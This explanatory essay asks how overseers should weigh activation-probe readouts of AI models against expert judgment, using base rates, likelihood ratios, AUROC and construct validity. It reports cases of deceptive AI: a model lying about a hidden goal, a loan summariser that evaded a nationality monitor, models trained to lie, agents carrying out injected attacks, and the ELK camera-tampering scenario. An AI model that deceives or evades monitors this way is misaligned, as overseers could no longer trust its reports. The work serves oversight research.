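# When an activation readout contradicts an expert: which should overseers trust?

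## What an activation readout is and how its errors are counted

An activation readout is a procedure that turns numbers recorded inside an AI model into a claim. The claim may be a score for how likely an answer is to be false, a label such as "deceptive", or a plain-English sentence about what the model is processing. Readouts began as research tools for studying how neural networks work, and some developers now use them to monitor systems in public use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, reports that Google has added them to live deployments of its Gemini models.

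An activation readout and a human expert sometimes disagree about the same answer. The overseer, meaning the person or body that has to decide what to believe and do about an AI system's output, then has no obvious way to choose between them. An expert here is someone with recognised competence in the matter at issue, such as medicine or the auditing of AI systems. How much weight a readout deserves against an expert's judgment depends first on what kind of measurement it is and how often it is wrong.

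### From activations to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token. Each number is an activation, and the whole list is a vector. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. For each prompt, the experiment in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) recorded 35 of these vectors, one at the input stage and one at each layer, for a total of 89,600 numbers. It recorded them all at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer.

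Nobody can read such a list directly. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from it, and the type that researchers have studied most is the linear probe. To build one for false statements, an engineer feeds the model a set of statements that she already knows to be true or false. For each one she records the vector h at a chosen layer and token, and attaches the label 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, then finds the weights w and the constant b that bring

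p = σ(w·h + b)

as close as possible to the labels. The term w·h is a weighted sum: multiply each activation by its own weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 3 becomes about 0.95. There is an even simpler recipe, which Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare with logistic regression. It takes the average vector of the false examples, subtracts the average vector of the true ones, and scores a new vector by how far it lies along the difference.

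*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares activation readouts to the decoding of brain scans, where neuroscientists train similar classifiers on images of brain activity. Unlike brain activity, a language model's activations can be recorded exactly. The same work describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, that sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy.

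A probe with 2,560 weights can reproduce almost any labelling of a few dozen examples, even a random one, so its success on its training examples is weak evidence that it works. Researchers therefore test it on examples they held out of training. Bajwa and Poesio hold out a fifth of theirs, as do Tillman and Mossing (2025) in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. The labels matter just as much. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a probe can find only a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled, and that it detects a correlation, which the model itself may not use.

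The probe produces a number, but an overseer must either act or not, so the last step is to set a threshold for p above which the probe raises a flag. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set theirs so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger it. The probe then flagged 95–99% of the deceptive replies in their tests, but they still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

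### Features and free text

Other readouts have no label fixed in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that engineers train to rebuild activation vectors from a few components, called features, out of a large dictionary. The one Tillman and Mossing trained for OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 512,000 features and used 64 at a time. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and writes a label for what they have in common, as Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

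Free-text readouts describe activations directly in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic in which one copy of the model writes a short description of a vector and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, although the descriptions sometimes contain plainly false details. Šekrst and Geld object that a successful rebuild shows only that the text identifies the vector, which a wrong description can also do. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into its input.

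### Why look inside when the text is there to read

An overseer may want more than a specialist's reading of an AI system's answer, because even a skilled reader may be unable to tell from the transcript whether the answer is honest. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. One denial is true and the other is a lie, but the transcripts have the same structure once the models' reasoning is removed. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

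A probe reuses numbers that the model already computes, so running it adds very little computation, whereas checking the answer with a second model takes more computation and asking a specialist takes that person's time. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model itself was a reasonable alternative to a probe, but that probes could do substantially better with enough labelled examples.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an exact limit on what activations can add. Let Y be the fact in question, A the activations and O everything the observer has. If O includes everything that went into computing A, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that the activations carry no further information about Y. An ideal reader with unlimited time would then gain nothing from the probe. Real readers have limited time and usually lack some of what went into computing A. In the hidden-goal case,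 the two models differ in their weights, which the transcript leaves out.

Activations often add little practical help in detecting plain factual mistakes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that they improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points or less over predictions from the prompt alone. The paper's explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which the model need not represent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result early in a model's reasoning. Activations added little across questions once the comparison accounted for difficulty, though they still helped distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question. The case for consulting a probe is therefore weaker for an honest mistake about a drug dose than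 for a lie about a hidden goal.

### A disputed drug dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer questions about drug doses. A doctor asks for an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the system recommends one. A clinical pharmacist approves the answer, but a probe on the model's activations flags it as false. The hospital's head of medication safety, who is the overseer, has to decide whether the patient gets the dose.

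This case is invented, but the difficulty occurs in practice. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three kidney cases to the free versions of six chatbots in the summer of 2025. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The chatbots' doses agreed with the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. Only 37% of the answers acknowledged any uncertainty. A busy reader might miss some of the errors. In one answer, Claude correctly scaled a dialysis flow rate for a 10-kilogram child and worked from a published model of the drug, but recommended 320–400 mg a day where the literature supported 800–1,200 mg.

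To know what a flag is worth, the overseer needs the probe's record on answers where she has the ground truth, the fact itself or the best independent record of it. Even that takes some choosing. Claude's doses agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 69% of the time, and with LexiComp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use, 28% of the time. Suppose that the hospital has settled on a standard and checked 1,000 past answers against it, with these results:

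| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong (100 out of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the probe flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). An overseer looking at a flag needs a fourth number, the share of flags that are correct. The probe flagged 125 answers and 80 of them were wrong, so that share is 64%.

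The likelihood ratio gives the same result by a different method, and separates the probe's evidence from the base rate. It is the probability of a flag on a wrong answer divided by the probability of a flag on a right one, which here is 80% over 5%, or 16. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh et al., 2009) explains the method for doctors. The base rate of 10% wrong answers is converted to odds of 1 to 9, then multiplied by the ratio. This gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that a flagged answer is wrong. An answer without a flag has a ratio of 20% over 95%, about 0.21, which lowers the chance of error from 10% to 2.3%. These calculations leave out the pharmacist's approval, which is also evidence and has its own likelihood ratio.

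Parikh and colleagues also note that a single cut-off loses information by reducing results that vary in degree to two categories. In the table above, a score just over the threshold and a score of 0.99 both count as a flag, although the higher score is normally stronger evidence. An overseer with enough past cases can calculate a separate ratio for each band of scores.

### What happens when errors are rare

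If the AI system improves until only 1 answer in 100 is wrong and the probe stays the same, then 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the probe flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 right answers, which is 495. Of the 575 flags, 80 are correct, or 14%. The likelihood ratio is still 16, but the starting odds that an answer is wrong have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99.

The base rate can also be much higher than 10%. It would be near 37%, based on Hambrick and colleagues' average, if we count every departure from the literature as an error. The table applies the same probe to 10,000 answers in each setting.

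| Base rate of wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2,960 | 315 | 90% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

So the figure "64% of flags are correct" depends on one hospital's questions and one version of the AI system as much as on the probe. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and the false-positive rate as generally stable for a given test, and the table assumes the same. That assumption should be checked for probes, because a change of subject matter can alter both rates and make the scores less well calibrated.

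*TRIAGE*, guidance on reporting medical AI, includes a worked example of a test with the same 80% sensitivity as the hospital's probe but a false-positive rate of 12.5%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 6.4. Yet 61.5% of the test's positive results are correct, nearly as many as the probe's 64%. These figures are consistent only if one person in five has the disease.

Experts often get this arithmetic wrong. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* cites repeated findings that most physicians cannot work out the chance of disease after a positive test. In its example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram has 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate, so only about 9% of the women who test positive have cancer. People do better with counts, such as 10 women in 1,000, than with percentages. A pharmacist who hears only that a probe "detects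 80% of errors" could easily trust its flag too much.

### Ranking and thresholds

Research papers mostly report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used it in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* to measure how much activations add to a detector that already has the prompt, the answer and the model's output probabilities. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

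AUROC, though, does not measure how many errors the overseer will have to deal with. The hospital's 100 wrong and 900 right answers make 90,000 pairs. In 68,400 of them only the wrong answer is flagged, so the probe has ranked the pair correctly. In 900 only the right one is, so the probe has ranked the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 20,700 both answers or neither are flagged, so the flags don't show how the probe ranked them. The same table of errors therefore fits any AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99.

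Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack with an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm verdict on that probe, but they show that a probe can rank cases well overall and still miss successful attacks at a strict threshold.

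A 5% false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, such as each check or each answer. If the hospital's probe checks a long answer at ten points, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on an entirely correct answer is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty checks, it is about 64%.

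## What the readout and the expert disagree about

When the hospital's probe flags a stated dose as false and the pharmacist approves the dose, they may not be contradicting each other. The pharmacist has made a claim about a drug and a patient, while the probe's score is at best evidence about how a model processed some text. Whether the two conflict, and what would show which is right, depends on what the overseer wants to know.

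An overseer may have a question about the world, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient. Clinical trials and the patient's blood levels bear on that. Or she may have a question about the model, such as whether it is giving an answer it takes to be false, or whether it thinks somebody is testing it. The relevant expert is then an auditor of AI systems, not a pharmacologist, and the evidence is how the model behaves when its situation changes. She may also want to know whether a case falls under a category people have defined for their own purposes, such as a "high-stakes" conversation. Once everyone has the facts, the only check on that verdict is the considered judgment of competent people.

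### From activations to the world

Drawing a conclusion about a drug from a probe's score takes two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The first is from the activations to what the model represents as true, and the second is from that to what is true.

Suppose the recommended dose of an antibiotic changed last year, after most of the model's training text was written. The system has been instructed to quote the hospital's current dosing table, so it gives the new dose, although nearly everything it learned in training favours the old one. The probe flags the answer and the pharmacist approves it. Both can be right, because the model can represent a correct dose as wrong. They contradict each other only if the overseer reads the flag as "unsafe". Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements the model believes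 to be false, and note that these can be objectively true. The reverse also happens when a model outputs a wrong dose that it learned as correct. A probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag that answer, but the pharmacist should object to it.

The hospital's record shows that 64% of flagged answers were wrong, but it doesn't separate the two inferences. Suppose the model represents 90% of flagged answers as false, and that 70% of those are wrong, along with 10% of the other flagged answers. The share of correct flags is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. A worse probe on a better-informed model could produce the same share. If the model represents only 70% of flagged answers as false, but 90% of those are wrong, along with 3% of the others, the share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 0.64. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a better probe needs to know which case applies, because a perfect reading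 of what the model represents would raise the share to 90% with the better-informed model but only to 70% with the other, where the remaining errors are the model's own.

### A readout that copies the expert

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and for hard questions the labels usually come from an expert. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this can go wrong. In its example, a vault with a camera guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a few of those produce good footage by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. If the model predicts that footage correctly, it presumably has internal information about the tampering or swap.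 The problem is to train a further component, called the reporter, to use that information to answer whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it carries over to harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the model's internal representation of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, because people judge those correctly, but their answers differ when the footage fools people. If the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

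Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and scores well, while training penalises the direct translator for correct answers. Suppose all the pharmacists who labelled the hospital's examples shared one false belief about a drug interaction. A probe that had learned to predict their opinion would pass the dangerous answers, and so would the pharmacist on duty. The overseer would see two sources agree, but both would rest on the same false belief. If such a probe contradicted the pharmacist on duty, that would suggest he had departed from what his colleagues would say. This is useful to know, but it isn't evidence that the model contains information they lack.

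In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Better labelling helps up to a point. If the person who secretly plans the tampering also labels the footage, she can label it correctly when other viewers don't know what happened. Her labels penalise a reporter that copies those viewers, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, which would still fail if the AI exploited a physical effect that no human understood. *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. A human simulator can satisfy that too, by using the internal state as a random seed to pick among the events that the footage allows.

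These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't rule out the human simulator, not that training will find it. Their hardest cases also involve an AI that understands things people cannot, which isn't true of most disputes about drug doses. A hospital can relabel some of its examples using measured blood levels or later outcomes, which the pharmacists didn't have when they judged the answers. Where those results contradict the pharmacists, the hospital can see whether the probe follows the pharmacists' judgment or something more accurate.

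### What it takes for a model to believe something

So far we have assumed that a model takes some statements to be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The beliefs that a probe decodes should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. This is hard to test because testers have to use settled facts, for which truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a probe that did well on simple statements. When they added negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France",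 its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

A readout is coherent if rewording a sentence leaves the decoded belief unchanged, and if a model that strongly believes a claim also strongly disbelieves its negation. Testers can check this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't think it is both even and odd. However, properties other than the model's beliefs can also meet this standard. Whether most Westerners believe a sentence is roughly coherent too, so a probe could pass while tracking popular opinion, much as a human simulator would.

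**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and job candidates alike. An overseer needs this standard most, because meeting it would justify testing a probe on subjects where she can check it and then using it on subjects where she can't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from earlier researchers, who found that the direction marking truth in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. They expect better decoding methods to make the standard easier to meet.

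The model should use the representation when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. If they push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it uses the representation. But a belief's effect depends on the rest of the model. For example, true beliefs help both an honest system and one trying to deceive people, but the two behave quite differently. Nobody understands how a language model works as a whole well enough to predict what every belief should do.

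Models may have no representation that meets these standards. If so, Herrmann and Levinstein think talk of belief would be much less helpful. For now, a probe that has passed only an accuracy test doesn't justify saying "the model believes this dose is wrong".

Researchers looked inside models partly because they thought that behaviour offered too little to go on. The behaviour of recent systems offers more. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 outputs on each case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They used 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. They then checked whether they could predict some of a model's responses from the others using a single number per case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief. This number ranked the withheld responses correctly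 about 80–95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones.

Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. So when nothing pushes a model to misstate its view, an overseer may learn most of what a probe would show by asking the model directly. Cases where the model has a reason to hide its view are harder.

Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs differ between runs of the same model. In the two models they examined for this, roughly half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. A probe reading therefore applies only to one run on one text. An auditor who asks the model the same question in a new conversation may get a different answer that is just as sincere.

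### Why labels for deception are unreliable

Disputes about the model are hard to settle even in a laboratory. To check a deception probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

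Behaviour can mislead without any intent to deceive. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Some AI systems that researchers have labelled deceptive look more like the dog. One had learned from its training to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Another was trained to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries alone don't show whether this was planned concealment or just a habit. An auditor may call them deceptive because they got past the monitor, while a probe for deceptive intent may not flag them, and both results may be correct.

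Role-play is a second source of doubtful labels. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, instructions cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. The model answered in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. Under MASK's rules, this is a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. Across the benchmark, when they told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always answered as Gemini again.

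*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) deals with role-play by choosing a definition. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", the position that the model's ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther on request is therefore lying. The paper justifies this definition on the practical ground that the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed to pick out falsehoods in this sense. An auditor who regards the flat-earther as acting could contradict a probe built on this definition without either being mistaken about the model, because the auditor's definition of "lie" is different.

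A prompt can also change the belief itself. Researchers often establish what a model believes in a neutral conversation, then label any contradiction elsewhere as a lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini instructions saying that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and they found it very hard to change its answer. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the plain instruction had probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a probe would be right not to flag it as a lie.

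Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear evidence in the conversation, the model's answer once they remove whatever pushed it to lie, and training in which it could not have done well without learning the fact. This approach is more tractable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because removing the pressure also changes the prompt, and the Qwen case shows that changing the prompt may change the belief.

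Training models to lie has a similar weakness. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models disbelieved what they said. Proving this disbelief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect some other way. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning, and concluded from the results that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

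Like the probe, the auditor has no track record on undisputed cases of strategic deception, because nobody has assembled a set of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents may provide firmer examples than a single conversational exchange, because agents act as well as talk. If an agent tells its user that it left a file alone, the auditor can compare that claim with logs showing that the agent deleted the file, although the false claim could still be an honest mistake.

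### Categories that people define

Some readouts try to detect a subjective category rather than a fact about the world or a belief. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the labels by scoring each text from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded everything between 4 and 7 as ambiguous, and they describe the concept of high stakes as "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent".

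Human annotators also checked samples by hand. When the scores were reduced to high or low stakes, pairs of annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4o 87% of the time. Agreement was lowest on a set of hostile prompts where cultural background often matters. There the annotators agreed with each other 58% of the time and with GPT-4o 75%, though the samples were small.

For a category like this, the overseer wants the human simulator that would be a failure in the diamond vault, provided that it copies careful judges. A readout can correct a reviewer who skimmed a long conversation and missed a threat in the middle. It can't show that all competent judges are wrong once they have read the conversation, understood the facts and thought it over, because their judgment defines the category. They can still share a false belief about the facts, for instance that a certain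 chemical is harmless, but that dispute is about the world, and a chemist can settle it.

The probe also makes mistakes that a careful reader can spot without running an experiment. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe classed the message as high-stakes, then as low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency". A question about how to harass people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona holiday itinerary.

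When competent judges disagree, as the annotators did about the hostile prompts, a readout that contradicts one reviewer may agree with another. The overseer then has to define "high-stakes" more precisely before she can count either verdict as an error.

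## Whether a readout measures what its name says

A "falsehood" probe that accurately predicts the labels of held-out examples may be responding to something else that correlates with falsehood throughout the dataset. The held-out examples come from the same dataset, so testing on them can't show which of the two the probe detects.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a demonstration that also applies to the hospital. Let T be 1 if a dose is wrong and 0 if it is right, and N be 1 if the drug is rare and 0 if it is common. A probe that outputs T alone ranks every wrong dose above every right one, so its AUROC is 1.0. A probe that outputs T + 0.5N has the same AUROC, because right doses score 0 or 0.5 and wrong ones score 1 or 1.5. But its score also rises when a rare drug replaces a common one, even if the dose is still right. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag every correct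 dose of a rare drug.

Psychologists ran into this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and it affects brain scans too. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure tracks the thing it is named after and not something that merely accompanies it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, look for four kinds of evidence of it in an activation readout:

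- **Convergent validity.** The readout agrees across different encodings of the same thing. A dose of 500 mg and a dose of half a gram should get the same score.
- **Discriminant validity.** It doesn't respond to features that are irrelevant to the thing in its name, such as how rare the drug is.
- **Nomological validity.** It relates to other quantities as theory predicts. A probe for what the model takes to be false should score an answer higher after the model has read convincing evidence against it.
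- **Causal validity.** The model's behaviour depends on whatever the readout measures.

The convergent and discriminant tests come from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 work, the nomological test from Cronbach and Meehl, and the causal test from research on neural networks.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known failure is on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. On negated facts from science, a topic left out of training, the probes were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have misjudged the negated forms of the roughly 82% of statements it judged correctly without the word.

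More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the test statements to the training set, along with 550 labelled negations about companies, and the new probes reached 53–60% accuracy. They concluded that their probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

Later work has narrowed this finding. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer of four newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated sentences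 above true ones (AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of sentence. This early-layer failure can't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from the last nine of LLaMA's 60 layers. The older model may have represented negation poorly.

With current models, an engineer may therefore be able to avoid the negation failure by choosing the right layer, but probes have other limits. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers for arithmetic than for facts, and that probes transfer much less well to statements that take several steps to check. Just telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probes found. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models contain many truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. A probe trained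 on standard doses may therefore fail on a dose the model has adjusted for body weight and kidney function.

### Searching for truth without labels

If labels can mislead, one response is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a probe p whose scores on the two texts behave like probabilities, by minimising this quantity over all the pairs:

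[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The right term is zero when one of the scores is 0, which keeps the search from settling on 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can fit the contrast-consistent search (CCS) formula. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. It would give the "yes" text a score of 1 and the "no" text a score of 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Both terms of the formula would then be zero for every pair, so a probe that tracks knowledge could do no better.

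Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the proof shows only that such probes exist and the search might not find them. The probes were supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts by that last word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative, and the probes predicted that opinion.

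The models in these experiments are long out of date, and even at the time, one trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traced the problem to features that vary strongly across the pairs, and proposed a way to normalise them out. The hospital should still watch for the same problem. If the text the model reads contains the pharmacist's note approving the dose, an unsupervised readout may pick up his opinion, and an overseer who treats the readout as separate evidence will then count the pharmacist's opinion twice.

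### Training examples that can't separate two explanations

Labels fail in a similar way when two things coincide in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. We therefore can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned.

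Jayabahu then used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. The probe's AUROC on those lies was 0.006. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. An auditor who saw only the first score could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, but the original probe had behaved just as a probe for the expected answer would. The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may only be reading a copy of it.

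A hospital could make the same mistake. If every training answer follows the dosing table and the table is always right, the training data can't distinguish a probe for "correct dose" from a probe for "dose in the table". The two probes will give different results when the table goes out of date, which is when the overseer most needs to know which one she has.

Usually the overlap is only partial. Klein trained many linear probes on text in which an irrelevant attribute matched the label 90% of the time. In restaurant reviews, for example, good service usually came with good food. Klein used edits that changed only the irrelevant attribute and measured how far each probe's score moved, as a share of the gap between the two classes. The table gives the range of these shifts among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

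| What the probe should detect | What the edit changed | Shift in Qwen2.5-7B | Shift in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | Use of "I" or "my" | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Use of "not" or "never" | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Two probes with the same accuracy on biographies could differ more than fourfold in how much they responded to gender. More accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive. The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. The probes also absorbed first-person wording at least as much as negation, even though first-person wording has nothing to do with sentiment in ordinary reviews, so the cause was the training data rather than a natural link between that wording and sentiment.

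Engineers can reduce this systematic shift. When Klein balanced the training examples, it mostly disappeared, although some remained in the restaurant reviews. Removing the average gender difference from the activations before training cut the shift on biographies from 22% to 7% in one comparison, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But these methods protect only against irrelevant attributes that the engineer has already identified.

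### Four tests of a single direction

Li and colleagues applied all four kinds of evidence to a direction that seemed to represent valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Such directions matter to people who ask whether AI systems have welfare. In the experiment, an agent moves through a maze described in text until a wind carries it onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message announces the outcome three steps ahead. The researchers computed the direction as the difference between average activations after good and bad outcomes, then checked what it tracked in four models.

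It did well on convergence. A direction fitted when the game reported scores as numbers still worked when the game reported them in words, and it kept at least 87% of its AUROC's margin above chance in every model. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the AUROC went from 0.942 to 0.930.

Discriminant validity was much worse. A direction fitted on announced outcomes and tested on unannounced ones kept only 24–55% of its AUROC margin above chance, even though the game had reported the same score in both cases. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.58. When the researchers edited the transcript to announce the opposite outcome, the reading reversed, although the agent had landed on the same tile. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what "valence" means. On some theories, a pleasant surprise differs in valence from the same reward when expected, so the reading should depend on the announcement.

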